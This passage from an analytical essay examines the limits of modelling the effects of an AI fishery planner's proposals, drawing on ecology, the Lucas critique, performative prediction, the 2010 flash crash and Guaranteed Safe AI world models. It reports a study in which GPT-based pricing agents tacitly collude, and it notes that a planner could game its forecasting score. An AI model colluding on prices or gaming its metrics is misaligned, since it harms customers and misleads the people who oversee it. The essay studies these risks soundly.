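Macquarie Island covers about 128 square kilometres in the Southern Ocean. Sealers' cats were living there by about 1820, and people brought rabbits some sixty years later. The rabbits badly damaged the vegetation. In 1978 the island's managers began releasing Myxoma virus, which kills rabbits. According to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Lessons learned from devastating effects of cat eradication on Macquarie Island*, the rabbit population fell from 130,000 to about 20,000, and much of the vegetation recovered within ten years. With fewer rabbits to eat, the cats ate more seabirds, so the managers set out to remove the cats and killed the last one in 2000. Rabbit numbers then rose rapidly, and large areas of vegetation changed again.

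Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues (2009), in *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island*, attributed the damage to the removal of the cats. Cats eat rabbits and rabbits eat plants, so it is easy to predict that removing cats will harm plants. Other ecologists disputed how much of the damage the removal explained.

In *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island*, Dowding, Murphy and colleagues pointed out that the virus had been failing at about the same time. Supplies became irregular in 1999, the producer made its last batch in October 2000, and that batch expired in April 2002. Twenty years of regrowth had also given rabbits plenty to eat. Cats had not stopped rabbits from settling on the island, or from reaching very high numbers before 1978. When Bergstrom's team modelled the whole period from 1974, the virus and rainfall predicted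 rabbit numbers best, and cats mattered only if the team left the virus out.

Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues replied with new data in *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited*. Their first models had treated the virus as either present or absent. They repeated the analysis for 1991 to 2006 using records of how many rabbits staff had hit each year with air-gun pellets soaked in the virus. Removing the cats accounted for about 20,000 extra rabbits on one estimate of the population and about 40,000 on another. The number of virus hits had a small effect in the first case and no significant effect in the second. They argued that in the early years the cats had far more seabirds to eat and so left the rabbits alone.

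Given the reply, the cats had probably been limiting rabbit numbers to some extent. I would not rely much on the exact share, because the two proposed causes overlap so closely in time.

Bergstrom and colleagues had to assume that from 2003 to 2006, most of the years without cats, the virus was still on the island but had very little effect. Even in hindsight, with decades of rabbit counts, the best available estimates differ by a factor of two.

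According to Dowding and colleagues, the 1996 cat plan recognised that rabbits might increase and set aside money for the virus. Bergstrom and colleagues answer that the plan gave the risk a single sentence. When the eradication began, nobody knew that the virus would go out of production. A community matrix for the island would have had rows for cats, rabbits and grasses, but none for the laboratory that made the virus. A FRAM model might have done better, because an analyst who entered the virus as a resource would have had to ask where it came from.

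Both sides accept that the cats had to be removed. They had been killing an estimated 60,000 seabirds a year, and in 2000 grey petrels bred on the island for the first time in more than eighty years.

In 2007 the Australian and Tasmanian governments committed A$24.7 million to removing rabbits, rats and mice together. Springer (2016), who also co-wrote the comment by Dowding and colleagues, describes the operation in *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species eradication in the sub-Antarctic*. Bad weather ended the first attempt in 2010 after helicopters had spread poison bait over about 8% of the island. Before the second attempt, staff released a different rabbit virus, which killed an estimated 80 to 90% of the rabbits. Helicopters then baited the whole island twice. Teams of hunters and dogs searched for survivors and killed only 13 more rabbits. The managers declared success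 in 2014, by which time the native plants were recovering well.

This plan did not require settling the argument about the cats, because what had kept rabbit numbers down no longer mattered once there were no rabbits left.

### Keeping every model that could be true

When nobody knows the strengths in a food web, an ecologist can try many possible values instead of choosing one. Attayde and Hansson (2001), in *Press perturbation experiments and the indeterminacy of ecological interactions*, recommended working out all the values that a strength could take and how likely each one is. Ensemble ecosystem modelling turns this idea into a procedure, which *Unlocking ensemble ecosystem modelling for large and complex networks* (2023) sets out:

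1. Draw growth rates and interaction strengths at random from ranges that express what ecologists already believe.
2. Keep the set if all the species can survive together (ecologists call this "feasible") and the community is stable. Otherwise discard it.
3. Repeat until there are enough sets, run the proposed action through each, and compare the results.

The models are usually generalised Lotka-Volterra equations, in which each species has a constant base growth rate, and every other species raises or lowers that rate in proportion to its own abundance.

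The invented seal example can serve as a very small ensemble. Suppose s, p and q are each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Hake then increase in 75% of the draws. If an ecologist decides that s cannot be above 0.5, the share drops to 55%, even though the ecosystem is the same. A reviewer should therefore ask where the ranges came from before treating "75% of models predict more hake" as the chance that the cull will work.

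The second step also assumes that hake will persist, because it discards every model in which they don't. That is an odd assumption for the invented hake stock, which has been shrinking for twenty years. *Ecosystem knowledge should replace coexistence and stability assumptions in ecological network modelling* (2024) argues for filtering the models by what ecologists know about the particular ecosystem.

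The Lotka-Volterra equations may also get feasibility and stability wrong. *Accuracy of the Lotka-Volterra model fails in strongly coupled microbial consumer-resource systems* (Mustri, Duan and Pawar, 2025) compared them with a more detailed mathematical model of microbes that compete for food and exchange chemicals. Where the microbes depended strongly on one another, the equations significantly misrepresented both properties. An ensemble built on them could therefore keep or discard the wrong sets. However, the comparison involved no living microbes.

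### Tests on microbes in the laboratory

Data could narrow the range of models. The most direct recent test of this used far better data than a fishery would have. *Ecosystem models cannot predict the consequences of conservation decisions* (Lubiana Botelho, Jeynes Smith and colleagues, 2024) used records from 110 laboratory microcosms, each holding three to five species of single-celled animals. Other researchers had counted every species by video each day for 19 days, under controlled conditions. The team fitted Lotka-Volterra models, which have 15 unknown numbers for three species and 35 for five. For each microcosm, they found 500 sets of values that fitted the counts about equally well.

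They then asked three things of the fitted models.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Fit the first 18 days and forecast day 19 | None of the 50 best models for any microcosm came within 25% for every species |
| Predict whether each species gains or loses when something keeps one species down | In 91% of cases, fewer than 85% of the models agreed |
| Identify how two species affect each other, for example as competitors or as predator and prey | The models agreed clearly on fewer than 1% of the relationships |

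The forecasts also did worse than assuming no change on the last day. The models agreed only that putting pressure on a species reduces its abundance.

The team simulated the disturbances instead of applying them to the microcosms, so the 91% figure measures how often the models disagreed with one another. We can't tell from it how often a clear majority of the models would have been right. All the data came from undisturbed communities. An experiment that removed some of one species and recorded the response might have ruled out many of the 500 models.

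In *Ecosystem Models Can Predict the Consequences of Conservation Management Decisions* (2025), the fisheries modellers Woodstock and Harris object to the general claim. They argue that simple Lotka-Volterra equations leave out things that moderate predation, such as predators getting full and prey hiding, which the models used by fisheries scientists often include. They also favour models of intermediate complexity, which contain only the groups that matter for a particular decision. Their examples of success include catch advice for forage fish off the American Atlantic coast and for gag grouper, where the model accounted for toxic algal blooms. Independent experts have reviewed such models before managers used them. This is good evidence that the models are useful, but a model can pass review and guide a decision without anyone having checked its forecast of the decision's effects.

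In *Calibrated Ecosystem Models Cannot Predict the Consequences of Conservation Management Decisions*, Lubiana Botelho, Jeynes-Smith and colleagues (2025) answered that they had never claimed that all ecosystem models are unreliable, and that one study cannot show how common the problem is. They had already tried a more nonlinear version of the model, penalties for overfitting and another measure of fit, but none improved the predictions. They doubt that more complicated equations would help, because these add more unknown parameters. But they concede that their equations may have been wrong for these communities. It is therefore still unclear how a well-chosen fishery model would do in the same kind of test.

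A study of gut bacteria suggests that the method of finding the interaction strengths matters as much as the equations. *Environmentally mediated interactions predict community assembly and invasion success* measured how well each species grew in liquid that another had already used, rather than inferring the interactions from counts of a whole community. A Lotka-Volterra model with these measurements predicted the final proportions well in most of 36 two-species cultures. The main exceptions were cases where one species could not grow at all in the other's liquid. The study also tested cultures of up to four species. Predicting which bacteria end up common is a different task from predicting the effect of a cull, and seals and hake cannot be tested in flasks. Still, the result favours measuring important links one at a time over fitting all of them at once to yearly surveys.

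### What the reviewers can get from a model

Models predict direct effects most reliably. In the invented fishery, fewer seals will eat fewer hake, and an ecologist can estimate the reduction from the seals' diet. The reduction may be small. *Marine Mammal Impacts in Exploited Ecosystems* (Morissette, Christensen and Pauly, 2012) examined seven ecosystem models and found that, worldwide, most of what marine mammals eat is not what fisheries mainly catch. An indirect effect can also cancel a small direct benefit more easily than a large one.

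Some indirect effects have the same direction in many models. The best-known example is the Volterra principle, that if both predator and prey die at a higher rate, prey become more abundant and predators less so. Predators that live on one kind of prey need a certain amount of it to replace their losses. When more predators die, they need more prey to replace those losses, so the prey population settles at a higher level. *Coexisting with large carnivores based on the Volterra principle* applies this to wildlife management.

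In the simplest model of this kind, the quota cut in the fishery plan would eventually produce more seals but no increase in hake. This result holds only if seals eat nothing but hake and hake have no limit on their own numbers. The seals in the invented example also eat another fish, so the reviewers can't apply the principle without first checking that its conditions hold.

A model can also indicate that part of a plan is unlikely to matter much. Oken and colleagues (2022) used a food-web model to study how oil spills affect a salt marsh in the Gulf of Mexico. Higher seabird mortality caused no major change in any group they examined. But higher mortality among predators in general produced a wide range of plausible responses, so the effects of a cull may be hard to predict.

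Differences between two runs of a model are often more reliable than the levels the model predicts. *Protection of coral reef fish delivers ecosystem-critical biocontrol of coral-eating starfish* compared runs of a Great Barrier Reef model that were identical, down to the random numbers, except for the policy. Any bias that affects both runs equally largely cancels out in the comparison. This doesn't help if the model lacks an important link, because both runs lack it. Reviewers can also try a management rule on many different models, a practice that *Multi-Model Ensembles in Ecosystem Modeling* recommends for decisions of this kind.

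When the direction of an effect is uncertain, a model can still identify the measurements that would settle it. Suppose the invented authority knows that p is 0.5 and that s is between 0.2 and 0.4. Hake are then certain to increase if q is below 0.4 and to decrease if it is above 0.8. If a study of seal diets found that q was 0.3, the reviewers would know that hake increase in this small model, without learning anything more about s. If the study found that q was 0.6, measuring q more precisely would not help, and the authority should spend its money on measuring s instead. It should also look for other fish that eat young hake, since each one adds a route that the three-species table leaves out.

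The planner could also change the plan so that its effect no longer depends on the unknown number, as the later eradication on Macquarie Island did. If boats caught enough of the other fish to stop it from increasing, the indirect loss would disappear and hake would gain s regardless of q. But the extra fishing might also increase the amount of hake that crews discard, so the reviewers would have to analyse the changed plan.

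## Can a market or an institution be modelled when it reacts to the plan?

Boat owners, brokers and judges can read a plan and change their behaviour in response, so a model fitted to their past behaviour may be accurate until the plan starts and wrong afterwards. A food-web model, by contrast, can treat the strength of each link as a fixed number, even if nobody can measure it, because seals don't change their diet in response to the announcement of a cull.

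### The Lucas critique

The best-known version of this argument is in the economist Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), which criticised the large statistical models economists used to compare government policies. Such a model gives the next state of the economy as F(y, x, θ, ε), where y is the present state, x contains the policy settings and ε stands for random shocks. θ contains numbers estimated from past data, such as the share of extra income that households spend. To compare policies, the economist changes x and keeps θ fixed. But θ summarises decisions people made while they expected the old policy to continue. If a new policy changes what they expect, θ changes too.

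Many of these models contained a lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Lucas showed how such a trade-off could appear in the data without being available to a government. Suppose a firm sees the price of its own product at once but has to guess the general price level. When its price rises, the firm can't tell whether people want more of its product or everything is getting dearer. It assumes a bit of both and produces somewhat more. In simplified form, Lucas's model then gives:

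output = trend + k × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose k is 0.5 and people expect 2% inflation. In years when inflation happens to reach 4%, output is 1% above trend, and a statistician may conclude that raising inflation by two points raises output by 1%. But if the government then holds inflation at 4%, firms come to expect 4%, and the gain disappears. The value of k also shrinks when the general price level becomes more erratic, because firms then infer less from a rise in their own prices.

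Lucas accepted that the models of his day forecast well over a few months, because forecasters kept adjusting their estimates as θ drifted. But he denied that this success was evidence about the effects of a policy change. If the AI planner in the invented fishery had predicted hake prices accurately for ten years, the reviewers would still know little about how accurate its predictions would be for a market in which boats can trade quota.

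The Lucas critique shows that relations can shift, but the size of the shift varies. Lucas reworked an estimate of how much a 1962 American tax credit had stimulated investment. When he let firms' expectations about future credits follow a known rule, the possible stimulus was several times larger. But many Keynesian economists doubted that such shifts explained the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s.

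### Models built on aims and costs

The usual response is to model what a policy doesn't change. Part of k in Lucas's model reflects tastes and technology, such as how easily firms can store their products, and he expected that part to stay fairly stable. An economist who knows what people want and what limits them can work out what they would do under an untried rule.

In the invented fishery, suppose hake sells for 3,000 a tonne, and an old boat spends 2,600 to catch a tonne while a new boat spends 2,000. The old boat's owner gains by leasing out quota at any price above 400 a tonne, and the new boat's owner gains by leasing it in at any price below 1,000. Once trading is legal, quota should therefore move from the old boat to the new one at a price between 400 and 1,000 a tonne. We can make this prediction even though there is no record of past trading.

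The prediction assumes that owners care mainly about money, but one may keep fishing so that a daughter can inherit the boat. It also assumes that the plan won't change costs. If half the boats in the northern port stop fishing, the ice plant may close, and the remaining boats will have to pay more for ice. And it covers only the people the economist thought to include, which could leave out the quota speculator.

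Expectations cause more trouble, because an owner who believes the hake will recover holds out for a higher price than one who doesn't. Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about the future match the true probabilities. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* shows how to run existing models of the American economy under this assumption.

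Lucas thought such forecasts could work only where policy follows a rule that people know and understand. He expected the response to be unpredictable if policy changes through a series of decisions with no announced pattern. He added that the novelty of the 1962 tax credit made it difficult, perhaps impossible, to infer what rule firms believed the government was following. Tradeable hake quota would be similarly new to the invented fishery.

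People may also try to forecast what policymakers will do. If skippers expect the minister to relax the quota before an election, they may keep their old boats regardless of the plan. Grossman reports in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* that the economists Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showed that Lucas's strategy for evaluating policy is open to his own critique. Grossman proposes modelling the policymakers' choices as well.

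Lucas concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must tell citizens what they plan to do. A fishery quota rule that the authority explains in advance and keeps to is therefore easier to analyse than one it adjusts every spring. The drawback is that owners can also plan around a rule they understand well.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Even if the rules stay the same, publishing a forecast can change behaviour. When the authority announces what it expects quota to cost next year, owners will consider the figure when deciding whether to sell. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give a general theory of forecasts that influence their own outcomes, which they call performative. In one of their examples, a bank expects a borrower to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

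Forecasters usually deal with changing data by refitting: they observe what happened, update the forecast and repeat. Whether this settles down depends on how strongly people react. Suppose that the price of quota in the invented fishery follows the rule

price = 150 + e × forecast

and that each year's forecast is the previous year's price. If e is negative, a high forecast pulls the price down, perhaps because it tempts more owners to offer their quota for sale.

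| Year | Forecast when e = −0.5 | Forecast when e = −1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 115 | 66 |
| 3 | 92.5 | 70.8 |
| 4 | 103.8 | 65.0 |
| 5 | 98.1 | 72.0 |

With e at −0.5, the forecasts settle at 100, because each one is half as far from 100 as the one before. With e at −1.2, a forecast of about 68.2 would come true, but each refitted forecast is 1.2 times as far from 68.2 as the last, so the forecasts swing wider and wider.

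Perdomo and colleagues call the strength of the reaction its sensitivity. Let θ be the settings of a forecasting model and D(θ) the distribution of outcomes that follows when people act on its forecasts. The reaction is ε-sensitive if, for any two settings θ and θ′, the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. They measure the distance between two distributions as the smallest average amount by which outcomes must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the quota example, ε is the absolute value of e.

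Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges to a single stable point if ε is smaller than γ/β, and that it can fail to converge otherwise. Here γ is a lower bound on how sharply the forecaster's penalty for errors curves as the forecast changes, and β is an upper bound on how quickly the penalty's slope changes when the forecast or the outcome changes. If the penalty is the square of the error in the quota price, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that e lies between −1 and 1, which agrees with the table.

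This condition requires a small change in the forecast to have only a small effect. Most earlier results on convergence depend on it, according to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026). Markets often contain thresholds that violate it. Suppose many owners sell when the forecast is 100 or more, which lowers the price to 80, and otherwise keep their quota, which raises the price to 120. No forecast can then come true, and the refitted forecast alternates between 80 and 120 forever.

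The theory also assumes that a given forecast has the same effect whenever the forecaster publishes it. Owners who lost money by trusting last year's forecast may pay less attention to this year's. An authority that publishes one forecast a year would learn the value of e slowly, and new investors could arrive and change it in the meantime.

When forecasts do settle, they are accurate, but the result may still be bad. At the price of 100, every owner in the northern port could sell out. The size of the forecasting error does not show whether the crews there have work.

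A stable forecast may not have the smallest average error. To adapt one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, suppose that a borrower's chance of default is 60% plus 0.2 times the bank's forecast. If the bank forecasts 75%, then 75% of such borrowers default. If it forecasts 83%, about 77% default, so the forecast is too high. But the average squared error falls slightly, from 0.188 to 0.183, because the higher forecast pushes more borrowers into default and makes the outcome easier to predict. When reactions are weak and the penalty meets certain conditions, the stable forecast is close to the one with the smallest error. In general, neither property implies the other, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains in its survey of the field.

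This is a reason not to judge an AI planner by its forecasting accuracy alone, because the planner can improve its score by making the market more predictable in a harmful way. The reviewers could also treat publishing a forecast as one of the authority's control actions and give it its own row in the table of unsafe control actions, next to quotas and permits.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

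On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then mostly recovered in little more than half an hour. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the two American market regulators. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it already held. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went through.

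High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell very quickly, bought some of the contracts. Arbitrageurs bought others and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. CNNMoney (2010) explained that the selling program placed more orders as trading volume rose.

But volume can rise without more people wanting to hold the contracts. If ten traders pass one contract round a circle, they add ten trades to the count, although none of them wants to keep it. At the height of the crash, high-frequency traders were rapidly passing the same contracts back and forth among themselves, which the report likened to a game of hot potato. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the report's warning that high volume is not always a reliable sign of liquidity, the ability to sell without driving the price down.

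In STPA terms, the selling program had a flawed process model. The trading volume figures were correct, but they did not measure how much more the market could absorb.

By 2:45:28, there were offers to buy fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, after which the price steadied and began to recover. Some individual shares and funds kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. By 3:08, most prices were back near their earlier levels.

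In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every trading account's E-mini transactions on that day and the three days before. They found that short-term intermediaries, including the high-frequency traders, never held a combined net position of more than 6,000 contracts. These intermediaries could therefore absorb only a small part of the 75,000-contract sell order, so the program had to sell most of the contracts to others.

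The relation between high-frequency traders' holdings and price changes was the same during the crash as on the ordinary days before it. A reviewer who had watched these traders on 5 May could have predicted how they would behave on 6 May, but not that their behaviour, combined with the selling program, would contribute to a crash. An earlier version of the study, by Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011), concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse.

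The cause remained in dispute for years. In 2015 American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a London-based trader, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing large orders to move the price and then cancelling them. *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* analysed all the orders, including those that never led to a trade, at one-millisecond intervals. It found it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders had caused the crash, and found the official account consistent with the data. Aldrich, who co-wrote the paper, told UC Santa Cruz, his university, that Sarao had indeed been spoofing. Researchers even disagreed about what the selling program did. The data company Nanex argued that it never submitted orders designed to trade immediately, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half its orders were of that type.

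The regulators' account has the better support, but it does not make the selling program the only cause. In *Crash Cart* (2010), a statement on the report, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton said there was "no one culprit". Investors were already nervous about European debt, and buyers were becoming scarce before the program started. It would have been very hard that morning to forecast the size of the fall, but much easier to ask what a program with no price limit would do if volume rose while buyers disappeared.

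### Pricing agents that nobody told to collude

Pricing software can produce a more lasting form of interaction. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two pricing agents in a simulated market, each acting for one firm. The agents ran on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023 and has since replaced. Each run lasted 300 periods. In every period, each agent set a price, then saw both prices and its own sales and profit. The agents could communicate only through their prices, and each kept notes for its own later use.

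The instructions told each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The experimenters tried two versions, with 21 runs of each. The first repeated the importance of profit, and the second mentioned that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, meaning the price the firms would charge if they met only once. The first version led to substantially higher prices than the second, and to profits close to those of a monopolist who owned both firms.

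| Simulated market, with a production cost of 1 per unit | Average price | Average profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive level | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, with the sentence about lower prices | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.2, with the sentence about profit | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| Monopoly level | 1.92 | 33.8 |

For the GPT-5.2 row, Fish and colleagues did seven runs at each of three currency scales in February 2026 to see whether a newer model would behave differently. They also report the same tendency, to varying degrees, in models from Anthropic and Google.

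High prices are hard to sustain because each firm can gain by undercutting the other. Under the experiment's demand formula, each firm earns about 34 per period if both charge the monopoly price. If one firm cuts its price to 1.60, it earns about 41 in that period and its rival's profit drops to about 17. The cut pays only if the rival does not respond by cutting its own price.

Fish and colleagues looked for signs that the agents took such a response into account. The agents tended to charge less after their rival had charged less, and this response was almost five times as strong with the version that led to higher prices. The researchers also reset runs to an earlier period, replaced an agent's written plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it choose a price again. This raised prices by 0.039 on average, about 5% of the markup that a monopolist would charge. Sentences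 about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. Concern about price wars therefore partly explains the higher prices, but these effects are too small to explain them fully.

The prices an agent will set are hard to predict from its instructions. In theory, firms that care less about the future should find it harder to sustain high prices. But when the experimenters told the agents to prefer profit sooner rather than later, the average price hardly changed (1.685 instead of 1.689). Asking the model doesn't help much either. ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, answered that it would not help a seller to collude. Fish and colleagues point out that several merchants could each receive this reassurance, hand their pricing over to a language model in good faith, and still end up with prices that harm their customers.

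These markets were much simpler than real ones. The main experiment had two sellers, fixed costs and no newcomers who might undercut them. When the two agents received different instructions, the one with the sentence about lower prices charged less and earned more, so competition between instructions might bring prices down. But real agents may have more ways to communicate. Fish and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models used other channels to collude. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) has since examined markets where sellers use different models, and *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) has examined ways to reduce collusion.

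The invented fishery could run into the same difficulty. Suppose three fishing companies each ask permission to let an AI agent lease quota for them. A reviewer reads each agent's instructions, finds nothing unlawful and approves all three. If the agents learn to keep lease prices high, a young skipper who needs quota to start fishing won't be able to afford it, even though none of the companies intended this. The reviewer could have found the problem only by studying the three agents together, which requires someone to know that all three exist.

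Small changes in wording could also affect public revenue if the authority sold quota by auction. Fish and colleagues ran auctions with two bidding agents. Agents told that lower bids bring higher profits often bid well below what the item was worth to them. When told instead that higher bids win more often, they bid almost the full value.

### Rules whose meaning changes later

Lucas's approach requires the public and the modeller to understand a rule in the same way. In a public institution, a rule may take effect before its meaning is settled, and the people who later decide what it means can change who controls what.

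Suppose the reviewers of the invented fishery plan ask for the rule that lets a boat lease quota to cover hake it has already caught. An official then has to decide how long after landing the fish the skipper may wait to lease the quota. If the northern office allows a week and the southern office allows a whole season, the authority's single rule creates two different systems, because southern boats can catch first and look for quota later.

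Companies interpret rules too. If only "active fishers" may hold quota, an investment firm can buy a rowing boat and a fishing licence and claim to be an active fisher. The rule has little effect unless an official objects.

Courts can change the authority's powers more directly. An owner might sue over a quota cut, and the judge would have to decide whether quota is a permission the authority can reduce or property it must pay compensation for. If it is property, "cut the total catch" remains on the list of control actions, but the authority may no longer be able to afford it.

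An analyst can draw a control structure for each of these interpretations, but can't know in advance which one will prevail. At Walkerton, the private laboratory considered test results confidential, and that alone removed a feedback loop. The reviewers can at least identify the terms the plan depends on, such as "active fisher", and draw the control structure for more than one interpretation of each. If a hazard appears under only one interpretation, they can ask for clearer wording before the minister signs.

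New Zealand's fisheries show how far such changes can go. In 1986 the government introduced tradeable quotas for its main commercial species by amending the Fisheries Act 1983, which already stated that nothing in it affected Māori fishing rights. Māori claimants relied on this provision, and in 1987 the High Court stopped the government from extending the scheme to more species while their claims were unresolved. The Maori Fisheries Act 1989 then transferred some quota to a Māori commission. A wider settlement in 1992 included money for Māori to buy half of Sealord, a large fishing company.

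Parliament also redefined the quota. At first it was a right to catch a fixed tonnage, so the government had to buy quota back to reduce the catch. In 1990 it became a share of a total catch that the government could lower.

A control structure drawn in 1986 might have shown a ministry acting on fishing companies. By 1992 Māori institutions had become major owners in the industry, and the ministry could cut catches without buying back quota. A careful reader of the 1983 Act could have seen that a court might intervene over its clause on Māori rights, but could hardly have predicted the settlement that followed.

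## Could an AI build the world model that reviewers lack?

Ecologists often can't tell which way a food web will move, and a model of a market can fail once people have read the plan. One response is to have AI systems build better models than people can, then require a mathematical proof that a plan is safe according to the model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of such approaches. If one of them worked for the invented fishery, the reviewers could check a proof instead of arguing about seals.

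### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts. The world model predicts the effects of the AI's output. The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier then shows that the output meets the specification according to the world model, either with a proof or with an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

For the fishery, a specification might be "the chance that the hake stock falls below 20,000 tonnes within ten years is under 1%". Reviewers would not need to understand how the planner arrived at its plan, because the verifier would check the plan itself. They would not need to follow the proof either. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of code can check a proof, even one that was very hard to find.

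The world model must cover all potential future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate them, which means allowing for everything that could happen and some things that couldn't. If a seal eats between one and two tonnes of hake a year, a model that allows anything from zero to three over-approximates its diet. A proof that holds for the whole range also holds for the true figure. But this works only for things the modeller has thought of, so widening the range for a seal's appetite would not account for the quota speculator.

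"World model" is a loose term. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers also apply it to video generators, learned simulators and models that jointly predict observations and actions. That paper and Dalrymple and colleagues both say that a world model needs to describe only what matters for its purpose. But it can be hard to know in advance what matters, as with the virus laboratory in the Macquarie Island case.

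### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if someone managed to build it.

| Level | World model | What it might be in the invented fishery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the AI's training data and design | The planner's advice alone |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect | A neural network that outputs hake numbers and quota prices |
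| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it takes existing human-made models seriously enough | An AI that writes hundreds of food-web and market models, including the ones ecologists already use |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The same models after biologists, economists and lawyers have checked every link |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law | A derivation of seals and skippers from physics |
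| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world | "The permit software never issues more cull permits than the minister approved" |

A single system can mix levels, for example by using level 5 for its sensors and a weaker level for people. Dalrymple and colleagues say nobody will be able to apply the rigour of level 5 to social phenomena. They also concede that people may be unable to write an accurate enough model by hand when an AI acts directly on human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. In these cases machine learning has to supply the model.

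They describe two main ways an AI could build the world model. A language model could write it as a probabilistic program, which is human-readable code that includes chance events. They expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main difficulties. Alternatively, a learning system could consider many possible models and weight each by how well it explains the data. This guards against being confidently wrong in new situations, a common fault of machine learning, but the weights are usually too hard to compute exactly, so the system has to approximate them.

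Their most ambitious example is an AI that designs climate interventions and verifies that they will stabilise the climate without harming the ecosystem. They list a model of "complex climate dynamics under various intervention regimes" as one component, so they do aim to cover open-ended systems eventually.

An AI could do much of the modelling work for the fishery. It could read every loan contract, court ruling and study of seal stomachs, and write far more candidate models than a fisheries department has time for. That would help where a link already exists but the reviewers don't know about it.

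But extra modelling effort can't replace missing measurements. Lubiana Botelho and colleagues fitted 500 sets of numbers to each microcosm, and a faster modeller would only have added more sets. An AI also can't look up a judgment that a court hasn't given yet, and neither can a human reader.

### Is an accurate enough model possible?

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world may be too complex or chaotic to model well enough. They answer in part that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that an unreliable model produces a weaker guarantee instead of a false one. Some of this uncertainty is Bayesian, meaning that the model assigns each alternative a probability, and some is Knightian, meaning that nobody has a basis for assigning probabilities.

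In the invented three-species food web, a verifier would not certify that the cull helps hake if nobody knew how heavily seals feed on the other fish. This is correct and protects the minister from a false guarantee, but the reviewers could already reach the same conclusion with a few lines of algebra. The model's uncertainty also covers only the alternatives that someone included in it.

Dalrymple and colleagues use a simple formula to show how doubt about the model weakens a guarantee. Suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a verifier has proved that a plan is safe for n steps according to the model. The plan is then safe in the real world with a probability of at least

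(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 0.001, this is about 0.90 after 100 steps and 0.37 after 1,000. To keep it above 0.99 for 1,000 steps, ε has to be about 0.00001. These figures are minimums, since a plan may be safe even if the model is wrong.

The formula assumes that the model's chance of being wrong at the next step is at most ε, however long it has been right so far. If the reviewers know only the overall error rate for each step, the guaranteed probability that all n steps are right falls to 1 − nε. With ε = 0.001, that is 0.90 after 100 steps and zero after 1,000.

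The fishery's reviewers have no obvious way to estimate ε. An engineer can estimate a door sensor's error rate by testing it, and about 3,000 independent trials without an error would give 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.001. But the fisheries authority surveys the stock only once a year. If a model had predicted twenty surveys in a row correctly, the same calculation would support an ε of about 0.14, and the guarantee for a ten-year plan would be about 0.22.

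Even that figure would come from years before anyone could trade quota. Dalrymple and colleagues make this point themselves when they criticise safety tests that lack a world model. They write that a million safe miles may be weak evidence that a self-driving car is safe if human drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them.

They also argue that if AI systems become powerful enough to be a serious danger, accurate enough models of the world should be possible. Many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans, which it could hardly do in a world that nobody can model. This is a good argument about an AI that sets out to take control and succeeds, but it is weaker for an AI that does harm by mistake. The selling program in the flash crash of 2010 did harm partly because its model of the market was poor. Even if a planner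 does contain an accurate model, the reviewers still have to extract it.

Finally, Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every method of making AI safe rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit. If nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, presumably nobody can ensure it by other means either. This seems right for a specification about outcomes, such as the size of the hake stock in ten years. But some methods need fewer assumptions than others. For example, making the train door safe did not require a forecast of the slide.

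### Letting people do anything in a set

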